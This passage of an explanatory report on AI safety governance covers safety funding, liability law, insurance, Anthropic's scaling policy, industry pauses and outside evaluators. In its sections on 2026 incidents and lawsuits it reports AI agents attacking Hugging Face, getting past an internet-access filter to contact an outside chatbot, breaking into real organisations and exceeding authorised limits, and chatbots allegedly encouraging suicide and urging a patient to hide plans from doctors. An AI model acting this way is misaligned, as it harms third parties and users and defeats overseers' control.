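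### How much money goes to safety research?

Spending figures for safety research count different things, and the examples below are not totals for governments, charities or companies.

| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's Alignment Project | £15 million, about $20 million | Funding for outside researchers at the project's launch in 2025, including money from partners |
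| Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving | $40 million | Planned grants from one call for technical safety research in 2025 |
| Anthropic's safety computing | Less than about $540 million | Estimate for the first half of 2026, without salaries |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026, including the cost of running models for customers |

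Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure, so the entire budget of Open Philanthropy's call for proposals would have covered about 20 hours of that spending. This comparison overstates the research gap, because some safety work needs little computing. But it shows why outside researchers struggle to repeat developers' largest experiments.

Companies do not always give safety work the resources they promise. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it.

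Employees of the developers could become major funders. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for ways to give away their new wealth, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. If its employees gave 1% of their estimated $232 billion in equity to safety research, they would provide $2.3 billion, nearly 60 times Open Philanthropy's call. But these donors would still have much of their wealth in the company, so they might hesitate to fund research that could delay its products. Their gifts would also raise an ethical problem by giving a few people great influence over a public question.

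### Could safety money make things worse?

Critics argue that safety research can speed up AI development. One example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop this method to make AI do what people want, but it also made language models much better products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

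Outside money may also replace money that developers would have spent on safety. Suppose a donor gives $100 million for safety research, and developers cut their own safety budgets by $60 million because they can use the results. Total spending on safety rises by only $40 million, and developers can spend the $60 million they saved on making models more capable.

Both problems are worst for research that developers would pay for anyway, such as work that makes a chatbot more reliable for customers. Donors can instead fund work on harms to people who aren't customers, or methods that many companies need but none would finance alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier, but this helps only if companies do pace themselves. If they race regardless, a method that makes models both safer and more useful may bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

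A related worry is that researchers will choose safety measures that improve whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' general capability scores with their results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher safety score and claim progress without doing any separate safety work.

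A test whose scores rise with capability can still measure something valuable, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But developers already have commercial reasons to make models more capable, so a donor who pays to raise scores on such a test may be funding an improvement that would have happened anyway. Before funding a method, the donor can ask whether it makes a model safer than an equally capable one.

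## Can courts and insurers make developers pay for risk?

Donors can pay for safety research that developers neglect, but a developer still loses little when its model injures a stranger. A court can change this by ordering the developer to compensate the victim. In the formula for safety spending, damages raise f, the share of the harm that the developer bears. An insurer that covers those damages also has a reason to prevent accidents.

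### What a victim has to prove

People can already sue AI developers under tort law, the rules on compensation for injuries. In the United States these rules come mainly from judges' decisions in earlier cases, and each state has its own. The usual standard is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- the developer owed the victim a duty of care;
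- the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken;
- this carelessness caused the injury, in a way the developer could have foreseen;
- the injury is of a kind that courts compensate.

Everyone has a general duty not to carelessly injure people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A developer owes this duty even to people who have never used its products, so tort law can protect people who have no contract with it.

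To decide whether a developer was careless, courts look at statutes, expert opinion and the industry's own standards. A developer will struggle to defend skipping a safety test that all its rivals run. But a company can still be found careless even if its rivals acted the same way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

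Causation is often harder to prove. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. The developer can also argue that the criminal caused the loss. That defence usually fails if the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have publicly acknowledged many kinds of misuse. However, some states have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and courts might treat AI developers the same way.

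The type of injury can also determine whether a claim succeeds. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that an online betting company had designed its product to be addictive, because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, the probability of the accident was $10 million divided by safety spending. The best amount for society to spend was $1 billion, which left a 1% risk.

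Suppose a court knows all this and considers any company that spends less than $1 billion on safety negligent. A company that spends $1 billion then owes nothing if the accident happens. If it spent only $500 million, it would face $2 billion in expected damages, so it spends the full amount. A company under strict liability also spends $1 billion, because that minimises the total of its safety costs and expected damages. But it is also liable for the remaining 1% risk, so its total expected cost is $2 billion.

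This affects whether the company releases the model at all. If the release would earn $1.5 billion before these costs, the company would gain $500 million under negligence and release the model, but it would lose $500 million under strict liability and hold the model back. Holding it back is better for society if the $1.5 billion is the whole benefit. But if the model would also bring the public $1 billion in benefits that nobody pays for, strict liability would stop a worthwhile release.

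A negligence claim also depends on which precautions a court can assess. The plaintiff has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts generally do not count not building the model as one. If lawyers and judges can assess only the tests and safeguards that other companies already use, a developer has little legal reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability, the developer gains from any precaution that works, even one that no court has considered.

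American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and unusual the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could qualify, but note that courts rarely add to the list and seldom hold manufacturers strictly liable on this basis for dangerous objects they have already sold. Product liability law is another possibility, but it is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others, and courts have usually treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical one.

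### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might award. Suppose a company with $100 billion of assets could cause any of five accidents, each with an expected harm of $1 billion:

| Possible accident | Most the company could pay | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of $50 billion harm | $50 billion | $1 billion |
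| 0.5% chance of $200 billion harm | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% chance of $1 trillion harm | $100 billion | $100 million |
| 0.01% chance of $10 trillion harm | $100 billion | $10 million |
| 0.001% chance of $100 trillion harm that also ends the courts | Nothing | Nothing |

If an accident would cause harm worth ten times the company's assets, the company ignores nine tenths of that harm. It ignores all of the harm if nobody would be left to sue or enforce a judgment. The five accidents are equally costly to society on average, but this company would gain a hundred times as much from preventing the smallest as from preventing the $10 trillion one. Liability alone therefore encourages safety work on moderate accidents rather than the worst ones.

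Judges may weaken the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout did not decide whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because both depended on investors who might leave after a disaster. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

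Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but by the time of its stock market listing the company was worth far more and could pay $20 billion in cash several times over. The largest developers are therefore not judgment-proof in the way a small company is when an ordinary industrial accident bankrupts it. They still could not pay for a catastrophe that cost several trillion dollars, especially since their shares would probably collapse after it.

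Trout also doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason developers take too much risk. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Competition, overconfidence and the cost of research that rivals can copy seem to him at least as important.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of uninsurable catastrophes while the companies can still pay. He would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's compensation. Courts sometimes award them when a company has harmed many people but few are likely to win a lawsuit. If only one victim in four could prove a claim, each successful victim would have to receive four times their actual loss for the company to bear the full cost. Weil would apply similar reasoning to a near miss,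 a smaller accident that revealed a risk of something far worse.

For example, suppose a company with $100 billion of assets releases an AI agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its control and causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can pay at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to prevent the other $990 million of expected harm.

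Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the same flaw will cause a smaller accident, in which the agent escapes briefly and does $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers. To make the company bear the missing $990 million, the court would have to award $9.9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, which is $990 million divided by the 10% chance of that accident. A company that expected such an award would weigh the whole risk before releasing the agent.

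The award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure, and opposing experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. If the company's experts persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, the same calculation would give $99 million instead of $9.9 billion.

Existing law is also a serious obstacle. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary carelessness, and they have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is almost 200 times the compensation. Legislators could remove the recklessness requirement, but they could not overrule the Supreme Court on the constitution. A fine or tax that the company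 owed to the state might avoid this problem.

A developer could also respond by hiding near misses or paying victims to settle quietly. A start-up worth $1 billion could not pay a $9.9 billion award either. Weil accepts that his method fails for any catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller accident.

### The lawsuits so far

Most of the leading AI injury cases concern people who died by suicide or killed others after long conversations with chatbots. Courts have so far dealt mainly with preliminary questions, so the families' allegations are largely untested.

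In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida family sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). Character.AI agreed to settle this and similar cases in January 2026, according to AI Productivity. A settlement sets no precedent, so the case left the main legal questions open.

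Lawyers disagree about what the early ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets it as treating the chatbot as a product, because the claims concerned its design. A Mondaq article that takes the defendants' side treats that question as undecided. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the US constitution's free speech protection covers chatbots, which would defeat most injury claims if higher courts agreed.

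OpenAI faces the largest group of cases. In early 2026, a San Francisco court put 12 of them under one judge. The request to coordinate them described eight, five of which involved deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four alleged that OpenAI broke California's law against assisting suicide, which would be strong evidence of negligence because the law is meant to protect people. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more.

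Causation is central to many of these cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies this and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The parents of an engineer with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. They hope to prove carelessness by pointing to OpenAI's published rules for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The rules strictly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but treat medical advice more flexibly, so the parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm safeguard and chose not to build one for medical advice.

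Claims by people who never used the chatbot matter more for catastrophic risk, because they test whether a developer must protect strangers. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November 2026, it was still asking the court to dismiss the victims' amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to report a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

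Both kinds of claim arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the suit over Soelberg's death because of the state case. The judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that a design that encourages harm to others may raise different questions from one that encourages self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

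A father has also sued Google, alleging in March 2026 that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings in such cases could force companies to improve safeguards even if Congress does nothing.

State governments can sue too. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer laws, each in its own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

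Cases against social media companies suggest that claims about harmful design can succeed. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against prominent platforms in March 2026 for harm to children. But tort cases can take years or decades, while developers release new models every few months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits against it, from its consumer app in February 2026. The suits may have contributed, but critics also had other reasons for complaining that the model was too agreeable.

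### How insurance changes a company's behaviour

A developer can pay an insurer to take over some of its liability. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, so insurers try to reward careful behaviour.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss that it could afford to pay. A safety measure that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance and so save $5 million in expected losses. Whether the developer adopts the measure depends on its insurance:

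| Insurance | Developer's yearly saving from the measure | Does it adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the risk | $5 million | Yes |
| Fixed premium, but the developer pays the first $200 million | $1 million | No |
| Cover only for developers that adopt the measure | Keeps its cover | Yes, if the cover is worth more than the measure costs |

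In this example, insurance at best restores the incentive the developer had without it. Insurance can improve safety only if the company would otherwise be too careless. A start-up with $100 million of assets would save $500,000 a year from the same measure, because it cannot lose more than it has. If the law made it buy $1 billion of cover and the insurer based the premium on its risk, the start-up would save $5 million a year and adopt the measure.

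An insurer has to inspect a developer to know whether it really uses a safety measure. How much the insurer spends on inspections depends on the policy's limit, which is the most it has promised to pay. If an inspection halved a 1% chance of disaster, an insurer with a $50 million limit would save $250,000 on average. With a $20 billion limit, it would save $100 million, enough to pay for a team of researchers.

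Exclusions, the losses an insurer refuses to cover, can also change behaviour. A developer might have a person supervise bank transfers if its policy excluded losses from unsupervised ones. But excluding everything related to AI gives developers no guidance about which precautions to take.

Trout finds that some insurers improved safety by writing safety codes, inspecting companies, paying for research or lobbying for stricter laws. Others failed, setting premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraging companies to comply only on paper and hide information. He concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce rare catastrophes that mainly harm outsiders, because customers already push companies to prevent ordinary product faults.

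Frontier AI meets several of Trout's conditions. Developers race for market share, and safety research helps their rivals. An accident at one company could damage the reputation of them all, as Three Mile Island did in nuclear power. Founders may also be too confident that nothing will go wrong. Trout therefore sees considerable potential for insurers, but expects them to realise it only if the market has the right structure. He prefers a specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks. It could pay for safety research and benefit from the results at every company it covered, and it would not have to undercut competitors.

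### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers offer hardly any cover on the scale that the largest AI developers might need. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the insurance group Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic takes in $50 million in less than seven hours at its third-quarter revenue rate. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it were available.

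In its prospectus, Anthropic similarly warned investors that a catastrophic AI accident might be more than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, the legal publication National Law Review reports. The company added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

Businesses that use AI usually rely on older insurance policies that do not mention it. This "silent" coverage accounts for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover, according to figures from the broker Aon in the Hindustan Times article. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers could owe money for risks they never priced. But Trout notes that standard policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured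 against an AI catastrophe.

Many insurers are now giving themselves the option to refuse AI claims. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 states, but it describes their use as limited so far. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional AI exclusions in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked regulators to approve exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise its clients to go elsewhere.

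RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Most incidents involved misinformation, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Reported incidents are therefore a poor guide to the claims insurers will have to pay. So are past claims, because the number of lawsuits is growing quickly. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cites more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025.

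RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses under many kinds of policy at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and can plan for it. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, a single fault could produce $10 billion of claims in a day.

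CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal". It reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk, and strains five more. Withdrawal may discourage businesses from using AI where a mistake would be expensive, or lead them to demand that the developer cover the loss. But developers don't learn from it which safety measures would get them insured.

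Even the small policies now on sale can produce useful information, because insurers often test an AI system before they agree to cover it, though the tests may not match the real danger. Hunton notes that some policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. A frontier developer would struggle to meet either condition.

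David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could help enforce the White House accord of September 2026. If staff had reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. This would give directors a reason to fix the problem, but could also make them prefer not to hear about it.

### Compulsory insurance, pools and public money

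A government can create demand for catastrophe insurance by making developers buy it. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms. Trout warns that a broad requirement with low coverage limits would mostly cover small accidents, which insurers can already cover. He proposes a narrower requirement for catastrophic risks. Developers could not meet it through an insurer that they own alone, because that would leave both the risk and the decision about how much care to take with the same managers.

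An insurer would have to set a premium with almost no data on past losses. For $20 billion of cover, a fair premium is $20 million a year if the annual chance of a total loss is one in 1,000, but only $200,000 if it is one in 100,000. A $200,000 premium would hardly affect a developer's plans. The insurer's right to refuse cover could therefore matter more than the premium, but that right would also let a private company stop a model's release.

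The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear plant operator must buy private insurance for its own site. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the large reactors pay into a common fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurance and the fund, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for any damage beyond that. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap allows quick compensation but does not limit the harm itself. They add that operators remain liable for damage by intruders if security was inadequate, and think AI companies should be responsible for misuse in the same way.

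Suppose five AI developers had a similar arrangement. Each buys $5 billion of insurance, and each promises up to $20 billion more after an accident at any of the five. A victim fund of $105 billion would then be available:

| Source of money after an accident at one developer | Amount |
|---|---|
| That developer's insurer | $5 billion |
| That developer | $20 billion |
| The four other developers | $80 billion |

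Each company would lose $20 billion if a rival had a serious accident. Unlike ordinary liability, that would give it a reason to share safety research and insist on inspections. But the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would still receive only about a tenth of their losses.

The arrangement could make a large developer less careful about its own models. A company worth more than $1 trillion might otherwise have to pay the whole $105 billion itself, and possibly much more, but under the cap it would pay $20 billion and its rivals would pay four times as much. The nuclear model therefore suits companies that are small compared with the damage they could do. A law for the largest AI developers could keep the common fund without capping the liability of the company at fault, but those developers might then have less reason to support it.

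Some industry officials want the federal government to pay for AI losses beyond what private insurers can cover, according to Hindustan Times. This would protect victims, and might persuade insurers to enter the market by limiting their losses. But if developers got this cover for free, the public would be subsidising their risk. Suppose the government covered $900 billion of a developer's losses above the first $100 billion, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of having to pay it all. A fair premium would be $90 million a year, so free cover would be a subsidy of that amount.

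Trout has suggested that governments charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters that no private insurer can cover, and spend the money on safety. The premium would work as a tax on dangerous development. Because developers would pay it in advance, it could cover even a catastrophe that left no working courts to award damages. But the government would have to estimate the risk, and developers would lobby for a low estimate. Even without formal government insurance, companies may expect a rescue if they become too important to fail, and take more risk as a result.

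### What requires a statute

Much of this system can work without new legislation. Injured people can sue under existing tort law and ask courts to treat chatbots as products or frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. Large customers can refuse to buy from a developer that lacks liability insurance. Insurers can inspect models and refuse to cover risky practices, and developers could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout doubts that developers will set one up for catastrophic risks unless the law requires it, since each would be paying for protection that mostly benefits strangers and rivals.

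Only legislators can make catastrophe insurance compulsory, force every developer to join a pool, or commit public money to a backstop. Capping liability also requires a statute, as does protecting developers from lawsuits if they obtain a safety certificate. Courts could extend strict liability on their own, but only when a case reaches them. A legislature can tell developers what they would be liable for while there is still time to change a model or delay its release.

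Even a strong American statute would have limited reach abroad. A foreign developer could injure people in the United States but have few assets there for a court to seize, so Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Liability would also do little to restrain a state that ran its own AI laboratory, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and their officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

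## Can companies restrain themselves and one another without the state?

A developer can slow down without a court or legislature requiring it. It can promise to stop if its models become too dangerous, or agree on limits with its rivals. A company gives up little under such a promise until it has to hold back while its competitors continue.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model became capable of, say, helping to produce biological weapons, and to pause if it could not build them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

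Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

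In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

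Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

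Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. Anthropic will probably attract less if it reports a high risk and defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat. They argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

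Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders can at least criticise these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on AI research and development and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

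Anthropic could drop its promise because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July of that year.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paused work was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

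A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the suspension to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

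Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

It is hard to see what rivals gained. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced its next model eight days later, but both companies must have prepared these launches long before the incident. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue still rose from above $40 billion in August to nearly $70 billion in late September, if Axios' unnamed sources are right. Anthropic still released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after announcing its pause.

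These decisions are evidence that a developer can pause work for a few weeks and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence that a developer would pause for longer, or before an accident. Each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and had its own reasons to fix a model that attacked other companies' computers.

### How well did companies keep earlier promises?

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, including promises to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year.

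*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) breaks each commitment into specific criteria and scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

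A zero means a company had published nothing that met the criteria. Some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the study probably measures openness better than safety. But the public cannot give a company credit for a promise without a way to check that the company kept it.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to make promises easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

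His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

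Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" without promising anything specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down. He said companies should simply not release a product unless they are confident it is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

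Six METR employees were working inside Anthropic by mid-October, under terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

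Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners, backed by decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the evaluators' access as the kind of oversight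 people had been asking for.

An AI company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot assessment, points out that METR had let companies withdraw without announcement. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be cautious about criticizing it.

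The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions METR's independence, claiming that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

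### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its first major findings from Anthropic's internal data on 5 November 2026. The project began before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their work, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the findings give an idea of what such access can reveal.

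Researchers spent about 11 weeks examining training data, computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that development was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The central estimate comes from Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about this estimate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees told METR that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR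 considered these answers very weak evidence.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public models alone. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models since the summer and finished the last one in September or October. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September.

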